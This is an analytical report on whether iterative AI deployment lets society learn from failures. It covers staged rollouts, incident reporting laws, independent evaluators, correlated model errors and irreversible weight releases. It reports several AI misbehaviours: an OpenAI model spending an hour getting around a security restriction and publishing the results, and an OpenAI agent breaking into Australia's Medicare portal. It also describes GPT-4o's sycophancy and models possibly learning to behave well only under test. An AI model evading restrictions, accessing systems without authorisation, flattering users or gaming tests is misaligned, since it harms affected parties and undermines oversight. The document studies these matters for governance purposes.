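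Brundage seems right that OpenAI's release of GPT-2 was staged deployment, and it was an easy way to find out whether the fears were justified. But it also showed how little control one company has over when a model becomes available. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full-size model, three months before OpenAI released the original. The lack of strong evidence of misuse was also less reassuring than it sounded, because nobody could reliably count machine-written text online.

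Other critics doubt that lessons carry over from one model to the next. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive". OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. Earlier models had given up when a security restriction blocked them, but a new one, built to work alone for long periods, kept looking for a way around. In one case it spent an hour finding one, then posted its results on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour.

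OpenAI sees the same episode as support for its policy. Access to the model was monitored and limited to its own staff, so the company could pause access, turn the failures into new tests and add a monitor that reviews long sequences of actions. It then restored limited use. This is good evidence for starting small, but weaker evidence about releasing a model to the public. Even the small start was not fully reversible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other researchers had already seen the new technique and were using it in their own work.

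Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI, told Nolan that gradual release can expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have dealt with it. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, supports iterative deployment for now, but only if developers also use it to work out when to stop. It adds that releases affect more than their users. ChatGPT set off a rush of investment in AI, which a study of its users would not have revealed.

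### Four episodes

| Episode | First exposure | First notice | Who noticed | Cause known | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April 2025 | Users and OpenAI | Provisionally, 2 May 2025 | Old version restored from 28 April |
| Chatbots and vulnerable users | By early 2023 | March 2023 | Families | Still in dispute | Partial, from September 2025 |
| Grok's sexualised images | May 2025, and on a large scale from late December | May 2025, and again within days in December | Reporters and people in the pictures | At once | Partial, from 9 January 2026 |
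| Medicare portal breach | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | OpenAI's security team | By 10 September 2026 | Portal repairs under way by 14 September, and new OpenAI safeguards |

The GPT-4o update came closest to what OpenAI's argument predicts. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported widespread complaints within days of the update that the chatbot praised almost any idea, including delusions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

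OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company did not catch sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, before it released a model update. The update had passed automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users. It had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI initially thought that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

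The small trial measured whether people liked the model, which was a poor way to detect that it flattered them too much. Further stages using the same measure would only have made OpenAI more confident. The Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot similarly failed to realise that they had learned less. OpenAI has since said that it will let testers' doubts block a launch even when the metrics look good.

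The rollback ended the flattery, but it could not show whether the update had seriously harmed anyone. If the update reached all 500 million users and seriously harmed one in a million, it harmed 500 people, and hardly any of them could be identified from complaints about tone.

Harm to vulnerable users has come to light much more slowly. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on a companion app, according to his widow. A 14-year-old in Florida died in February 2024, and his mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI that October. In April 2025 a 16-year-old in California died. His parents found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI in August. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month, two and a half years after the Belgian report. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having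 open-ended conversations in November. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed in October, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. OpenAI points to the protections it has added for young people.

It is hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a user's harm, because people in distress may turn to chatbots and some of them would have come to harm anyway. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people. The figure does not show that ChatGPT made anyone worse, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. A more useful study would compare outcomes for similar users given different versions of the model, but outsiders can't run it without OpenAI's data.

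In May 2025, reporters found that Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, would partly undress women in photographs when users asked. In late December, after X made it easier to edit other people's pictures, users began flooding the site with sexualised images of women and some children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million such images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The cause was clear without an investigation, since Grok was doing what users asked.

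Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so the next day. Both restored access after receiving assurances about safeguards. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general on 14 January, and the European Commission on 26 January. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it announced a block on editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters could still get some sexualised images in early February.

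It is hard to tell from this which response worked best, because X was changing the product during all of them. But deciding separately let some countries act within days instead of waiting for the slowest. The larger failure came earlier, since X had seven months after the first reports to fix the problem.

### Ninety-two days in Australia

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show where the delays occurred in the Medicare case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline in Australian time. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

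OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, and wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent, 92 days after the breach. OpenAI took more than half of that time to notice the breach, and nearly a third to tell the agency once it knew.

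According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The company apologised in its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In October, its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry that it had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

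The government's share of the delay had a different cause. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found that officials had good procedures for malicious attacks, but these were not designed to recognise something so new. Officials were unsure whether the incident was novel, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy.

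The four episodes suggest that people learn quickly when one example is enough to recognise the fault and many people can see it. Anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend in April could compare its replies with those of the week before and post the results. A single death after months of private conversation isn't enough to establish what caused it, and the Medicare agent had no customer who might have complained. OpenAI also corrected the fault quickly in April because it controlled every copy of the model and had the old version ready. Decentralisation contributed little to that speed, and many people were exposed to the fault because one company had changed the product for everyone almost at once.

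### Who holds the evidence?

Developers hold most of the evidence in their logs, but a log is useful only if someone searches it for the right thing. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By then it had held the evidence for nearly eight weeks without knowing it. OpenAI says it began the review after another incident in July, involving the AI company Hugging Face.

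Outsiders have mostly relied on public incident databases. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects cases that people submit, mainly from news reports. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically scans the news for incidents. Both help researchers find similar cases, and a school board considering a product could search them in an afternoon. But they contain little that reporters haven't discovered, so the Medicare breach could not have appeared in them before September. Like the American crash register, they also don't record how much the systems are used, so a rise in entries may reflect only more users or more interest from journalists.

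Legal duties to report could fill part of this gap. As of December 2026, the main ones for the most advanced models are these:

| Place | Status | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Due to start in January 2027 | 72 hours | A new state office |
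| European Union | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office |

These duties are narrow. California's mainly covers incidents that cause death or injury, or that involve a risk of catastrophe, and New York's is similar. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so it would probably have fallen outside both. Reports to California are also confidential. The state will publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027, but these may be too late and too vague to warn other users of the same model.

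Reporting deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, Australia would have heard 14 days sooner, or 26 days sooner with a 72-hour limit. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to look for incidents, for example by regularly searching logs for signs of unauthorised access.

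Australia had no such duty. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting within set times, including when AI systems misbehave without causing serious harm. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no reporting rule and set no date for one.

### Assessors inside the companies

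Companies can also let outsiders examine unpublished evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began giving a team from METR much the same access as its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to see this material and publish their conclusions.

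Anthropic has given the six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data or details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR. The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

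METR's first publications since the October announcement show both the value of this access and its limits. They came out under a broader rule that let Anthropic redact anything not already public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Someone who read only Anthropic's public report would have had much less basis for questioning the company's judgement.

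The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is harder to evaluate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions. METR added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, which gives other experts more reason to want to see it.

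A committee of the British parliament wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in late November. In reply, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, summarised METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. White declined to give the committee the full report, saying the redacted information could speed up other developers, but acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

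The concern about other developers has merit, because publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and it decides what to redact. In the American nuclear industry, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations passes detailed lessons from plant to plant. By contrast, METR can tell the public that it has seen something important, but rivals and regulators may not learn enough to change what they do. A government body with secure access to the unredacted evidence could check METR's reasoning without publishing the technical details.

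### Models that outsiders can't watch

Iterative deployment is supposed to let society learn alongside the developer, which can't happen when only the developer uses the model. The Medicare breach happened during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. On 20 July, OpenAI published its account of the persistent model as an example of catching problems through limited and monitored use. It did not yet know that another of its systems had broken into the Australian portal a month earlier.

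Keeping a model inside a company limits how many people use it, but it may not limit whom the model affects if it can reach the internet. It also prevents customers, reporters and competitors, who exposed the faults in GPT-4o and Grok, from examining the model. Laws have begun to address internal use. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The EU's rules apply to models that a company places on the market, so it is less clear how far they cover purely internal ones.

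Open-weight models create the opposite difficulty, because anyone can use them and nobody has to keep a log. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes models that run on personal computers, out of regulators' sight, and whose safety features users can remove. Running models locally also has benefits. A hospital can process patients' records without sending them to another company, and people living under censorship can work without a record of what they asked. Independent researchers can also examine an open-weight model more thoroughly than one they can reach only through a company's website. They can learn a lot about what it can do and still know very little about how people use it.

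Evidence of harm then has to come from victims, police or the websites where the results appear, and they often can't tell which model was responsible. Sokhansanj cites a report that found uses of generative AI in 80% of the countries that held elections in 2024, including deceptive posts, videos and news articles. Nobody identified the model except in a few cases where the creators said they had used ChatGPT. A developer trying to learn from these incidents would not know whether its model had been involved, and a correction would reach only the people who chose to download a new version.

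## When does trial and error fail?

Every failure described so far, from the missed knives in Utica to the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, left people able to study it and do better afterwards. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), argued that societies become safer mainly by learning from failures in this way. He opposed "trial without error", the rule that nobody may introduce a technology before solving the problems it will create. People discover many of those problems only by using the technology, so the rule would stop them from finding the problems they are required to solve.

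Wildavsky distinguished *anticipation*, which means predicting and preventing dangers, usually under central control, from *resilience*, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he argued that anticipation is better only under "rather strict conditions", when people know what will go wrong, when, how and how badly, and then act on that knowledge. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of Wildavsky's book, connects resilience to decentralisation by arguing that a free society lets many people try small new things, and although some come to harm, everyone learns where the dangers are before committing to a response. The think tank AEI (2024) used the same argument against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, because the bill seemed to assume that a government committee could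 choose the right safety measures.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. With such risks, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Before the first atomic bomb test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had to settle the question by calculation because nobody would have survived to learn from a mistake.

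Wildavsky and Bostrom disagree less than this suggests. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and Bostrom accepted that people had learned to manage ordinary disasters by trial and error. Learning from errors works best when a harm is limited, visible, quick to appear, traceable to its cause and reversible. Suppose a bad product would do 1 unit of harm in each of a thousand districts. If one district tries it first and the harm stays there, the trial does 1 unit of harm and prevents 999. If the harm spreads to every district, the trial does 1,000 units of harm and prevents none.

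Anticipation works best when people already understand the danger, so Martin Katzman, in a review for the Cato Institute, recommended anticipation for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic and resilience for unfamiliar ones. His advice is least helpful for a technology that is both unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic, as advanced AI may be, because nobody can predict the danger well or safely wait to see it.

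### Fifty districts, one model

Separate adopters limit harm only if they don't all fail together. Suppose half of the variation in how well AI tutors work comes from the underlying model and half from the district, and fifty districts buy tutors built on the same model. The correlation between any two districts' results is then 0.5. By the design-effect formula used earlier for pupils at one school, the fifty districts provide as much information about AI tutors in general as this many independent trials:

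50 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 2.

Even a thousand districts using the same model would provide only about two trials' worth of evidence. They would learn a lot about that model, and might find a rare fault in it sooner than if they had used different models. But they would learn little about whether another model would be better, and a serious fault could affect all of them at once, as one kind of crack did in France's reactors.

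If the fifty districts used ten unrelated models, with five districts on each, they would provide about 17 trials' worth of information. But models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of this agreement, but probably not most of it, given how common it is.

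*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same design-effect formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If models' effects on pupils were as correlated as these errors, the ten models in the example would provide about four trials' worth of information instead of 17.

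The correlation between different models' errors varies with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Newer models may differ from each other more or less than the ones in these studies, but buying from several companies doesn't guarantee independent trials.

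Shared errors can also make a harm harder to see, because companies increasingly use one model to check another. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how often pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models accept the same false claim. They estimated each model's judgement from its internal activity. Choosing two models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but hardly changed how often both were wrong. With one method of estimating judgements, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

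If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they both accept the same 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A district choosing a second model to check its tutor should therefore care more about the checker's accuracy than about who made it.

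The reasons models fail together are only partly clear. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports that small models trained on the same data, for tasks such as predicting credit risk, generally failed the same people more often. Results for larger shared models were mixed. In tests on photographs, models built on a shared model failed together less than models trained from scratch on the same narrow set of pictures. The method of adapting the shared model also mattered, so districts that customise a common model in different ways may see somewhat more varied failures than their use of the same model suggests.

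Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms take turns to hire from the same candidates, using either their own rankings or a more accurate algorithm. Suppose one candidate is strong and two are weak. Each firm's own staff rank the strong candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks the strong candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%.

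Suppose two firms are hiring from the same pool, and each can rank candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own staff. If both use the algorithm, one of them hires the strong candidate 80% of the time, since both miss that person whenever the algorithm ranks them last. If both rely on their own staff, the figure is 82.5%, because the second firm often hires the strong candidate when the first has missed them. Yet each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and both end up worse off. The loss in this example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. For learning, the more serious loss may be that neither firm makes a separate judgement, which would have shown that the algorithm was wrong.

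### When one release is enough

In the earlier pollution example, a district went ahead with a harmful trial because its neighbours would suffer most of the damage. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that people can take harmful actions too often even when everyone cares about the common good. Suppose ten developers could each release a model that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it as beneficial. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With thirty developers, the chance is nearly 80%.

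When each member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides what happens. A larger group will probably include someone more badly mistaken, even though its average judgement is usually more reliable. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. The graduates who copied GPT-2 overrode OpenAI's caution in this way, although that caution was probably unnecessary.

If the developers' errors were independent, a majority vote would almost remove the problem, because the chance that six or more of the ten misjudge the model would be about three in a million. But if they all rely on the same faulty safety test, they may all be wrong, and the vote won't help. Developers who can't communicate can each demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the mathematical model, an initiative's true value and each actor's error in estimating it both have a standard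 deviation of 1. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because any one party can block a beneficial technology. If ten governments must all approve it, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council veto as a real example of this power to block.

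Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own advice. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, argues that the historical record favours such people. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures. The objection is also much weaker when an action could do irreversible harm to everyone, because many successes can't make up for one disaster that prevents any further attempts.

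### Releases that nobody can undo

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, had a dozen or two European rabbits brought from England, reportedly expecting that a few "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Like Austin, someone who releases a model's weights cannot later reverse the decision.

An example shows how much the ability to withdraw a model should affect the decision to release it. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of bringing 10 units of benefit and a 10% chance of having a serious flaw. The flaw would cause 5 units of harm if the developer runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it quickly, but 50 if the developer publishes the weights. A year of limited use would reveal the flaw in time to prevent the harm, but would reduce the benefit of a good model from 10 units to 8.

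| | Release widely now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can withdraw the model | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |
| Nobody can withdraw the model | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |

The developer should release the first model now but wait to release the second, although both are equally likely to have a flaw. Wildavsky's argument for trials applies to the first model, and Bostrom's argument for caution applies to the second. A well-meaning developer could go wrong because publishing the weights has an expected value of 4, which looks beneficial until it is compared with waiting.

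Delaying the release of a model's weights is worthwhile only if limited use would reveal the flaw. Limited use might not reveal a flaw that appears only when someone removes the model's safeguards, because users of a hosted model can't remove them. The developer could ask outside testers to try removing them before it publishes the weights. A delay by one developer also prevents less harm if rivals will soon publish equally capable models, though every developer can make this argument and all of them can be wrong.

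### Lessons about last year's model

People may learn little even from a reversible harm if the model changes before they understand the harm. If a company replaces its model every six months and a study takes 18 months from start to publication, the published result describes a model from three versions ago. An update during a trial can also mix the effects of two versions. Suppose the first version of a tutor lowers what pupils learn in a year by 0.2 SD and its replacement raises it by 0.1 SD. A one-year trial that switches halfway would find a loss of about 0.05 SD, although neither version has that effect.

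Replacing a model can end a harm before anyone has understood it. Users benefit, but a later model may cause the same harm again. Researchers could detect this more easily if schools recorded which version pupils had used and developers kept old versions available for comparison. A short standard test after each update could also show whether an earlier finding was still likely to hold.

Trial and error depends on models changing in distinct steps. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that evaluators usually test a fixed model, so their results stay valid until the next update. If a model kept learning from its users, the results would start to go out of date at once. For example, when a coding assistant refuses to help with an attack, the user might explain that they are a security professional.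 Most users who say this are telling the truth, so an assistant that learns to satisfy its users may gradually refuse less often, even if nobody tries to corrupt it.

The most advanced models were not yet learning in this way at scale in January 2026, according to the Initiative. It suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version before it must be evaluated again, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned. But the methods for doing this are immature. If each district's copy also learned separately, a thousand districts that began with the same model might end up with a thousand different ones. The copies would fail together less often, but a warning from one district would be less useful to the others.

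### Is adoption slow enough?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think societies will mostly have time to learn. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. After a better model is invented, companies still have to build products from it, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, partly because of regulation.

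Evidence from 2026 supports part of this. By March, only about one in five Estonian upper secondary students used their free AI app each week. But active users of OpenAI's Codex more than quintupled in the first half of the year, so adoption can be very fast where a tool fits work people already do on computers. Slow adoption also doesn't guarantee learning. Computers spread slowly through Swedish schools, but good evidence still came too late to guide most purchases.

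Trial and error is also harder once people have adopted a product. They need years to build it into their work, but an update can change it for all of them within days, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did. When a more capable model arrives inside a product that people already use, it is less convincing to argue, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that the speed of progress in AI methods matters little because adoption limits its effects. METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate therefore matters even if few new organisations adopt its models.

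An AI system can cause harm before anyone adopts it. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect most risks to come from deployment rather than development. Services Australia hadn't chosen to use the agent, so being a cautious buyer could not have protected the agency.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that resilience works better than restricting who can have powerful AI. They think restrictions would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. If restrictions did work, many products would depend on a few models, and attackers could exploit the same weakness in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Kim and Kohli's results support the worry about shared weaknesses but also suggest that having more developers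 would help less than one might hope.

Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, including early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, would help regardless of who is right about AI's future. They are more cautious in recommending open releases to encourage competition, and admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one appeared. They also advise governments to be ready to change course. This is good advice for rules and subsidies, which a government can withdraw, but a government can't undo the release of a dangerous model's weights.

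### Which small failures give warning?

Trial and error can still protect against a disaster if smaller failures with the same cause come first. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 was one such failure, although the lesson didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island in time. AI risks differ in how likely they are to cause smaller failures before a disaster.

| Risk | Do small failures warn of large ones? | Reason |
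|---|---|---|
| Bad advice to individual users | Usually | Many similar cases come first, if someone collects them |
| Pupils learning less | Only with a comparison group | No single pupil's results reveal the harm |
| Fraud and cyberattacks | Often | Frequent small attacks reveal the methods, but a flaw in widely used software could make the next attack far larger |
| Failure of a widely shared model | Partly | A brief fault shows who depends on the model, but not how bad a fault could be |
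| Help with biological weapons | Rarely | Failed attempts are few and secret, and the first success could be a catastrophe |
| Loss of control | Uncertain | Small lapses may have the same causes as large ones, but a capable system might conceal them |

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that existing defences against biological weapons, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, also work against attackers who use AI. Governments would need to strengthen these defences in advance, since there may be no small attack to learn from.

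Loss of control is the hardest to classify, partly because people use the term for very different events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort these events by how severe they are and how hard to contain. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as human extinction, and Bostrom's objection applies in full only to this kind.

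By these definitions, the Medicare breach was probably a deviation. Under some of the other definitions that Stix and colleagues review, it wouldn't count as loss of control, because people could easily regain control. They warn that unclear definitions could make early warnings hard to recognise, while false alarms could lead people to dismiss the danger. A regulator could reduce both problems by deciding beforehand which kinds of lapse require investigation, such as any attempt by an agent to get around a security restriction.

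How a developer responds to a small lapse also affects whether the next one gives warning. Training the model until the lapse no longer appears in tests may remove the cause, or it may teach the model to behave well only when it detects a test. In the second case, the small failures would stop but the danger of a large one would remain.

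## How do staged, pluralistic and centralised deployment compare?

Whether small failures give warning also depends on how a society introduces a technology, because that affects how many people see the failures. Staged deployment means widening the use of one version in steps, pluralistic deployment means running several versions side by side, and centralised deployment means having one body approve or refuse a technology for everyone. A country can combine these approaches, but it helps to compare their simplest forms first.

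| | Staged | Pluralistic | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice a harm | Slow if the harm is rare, because few people use the product | Faster, if someone compares the versions | Fast for obvious faults, slow for harms that only a comparison group reveals |
| People exposed first | Few | Many, but not all to the same fault | Nobody after a refusal, everyone after an approval |
| Evidence of cause | Good, if a lottery picks the first users | Good, if someone planned the differences | Poor, unless the body runs a trial first |
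| Spread of the lesson | Feeds into the next stage | Depends on shared reports | One order reaches everyone |
| Ease of reversal | Easy while use is small | Easy, because alternatives are already running | Quick to order, but users may have nothing to switch to |
| One decision-maker's error or abuse | Limited at first by the size of the stage | Limited, unless one release can harm everyone | Affects everyone |

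### How a stage gate works

A stage gate is a decision point between one level of use and the next. Its designers should settle beforehand who takes part, what to measure, which results would stop the expansion, and who decides. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), established safety standards already call for goals and risk criteria at the planning stage, such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life". The paper also reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems, so a gate may have no measure for misuse.

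Suppose an AI tutor raises homework marks but lowers what pupils can do without it by 0.1 SD over a year. The country has 10,000 schools with 100 pupils each. For the first stage, the education ministry finds 104 schools that want the tutor and randomly picks 52 of them to start. This trial has about an 80% chance of detecting the loss if the ministry adjusts for the previous year's scores. But the ministry has to measure the loss with an exam that pupils sit without AI, because the tutor will pass the check at every stage if the ministry looks only at homework marks.

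The stopping rule matters as much as the measure. If the ministry expands use unless the trial finds a statistically significant loss, the harmful tutor has a 20% chance of being approved. If it expands use only when the results rule out a loss of more than 0.05 SD, that chance falls to about 4 in 10,000. However, a tutor with no effect on unaided skill would then pass only about 29% of the time, and would otherwise have to wait for a larger trial. The stricter rule makes more sense when the harm would be hard to undo.

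Who decides whether to release a model matters most when test results are unclear. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A government body with the same results might have waited.

A first stage doesn't have to involve the public. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend starting with simulations and gradually increasing exposure to possible harm. They also warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". If a school's timetabling agent and admissions agent are tested separately before moving to the next stage, both could pass and still cause problems when they start exchanging instructions.

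### Releasing to defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to a limited group of technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

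Anthropic chose the participants in this stage for what they could repair, so their experience is weak evidence of what ordinary users or criminals would do with the model. It does show how quickly defenders can act on what they find, and the early figures are discouraging. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. Maintainers may have fixed some others without anyone updating the ledger, but finding flaws was clearly no longer the slowest step.

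In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gave the general argument for using such a period. When a dangerous capability first appears, only a few companies can afford to build a model that has it, but the cost then falls until many others can too. Stopping this spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and research. Toner therefore advises societies to use the interval, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare.

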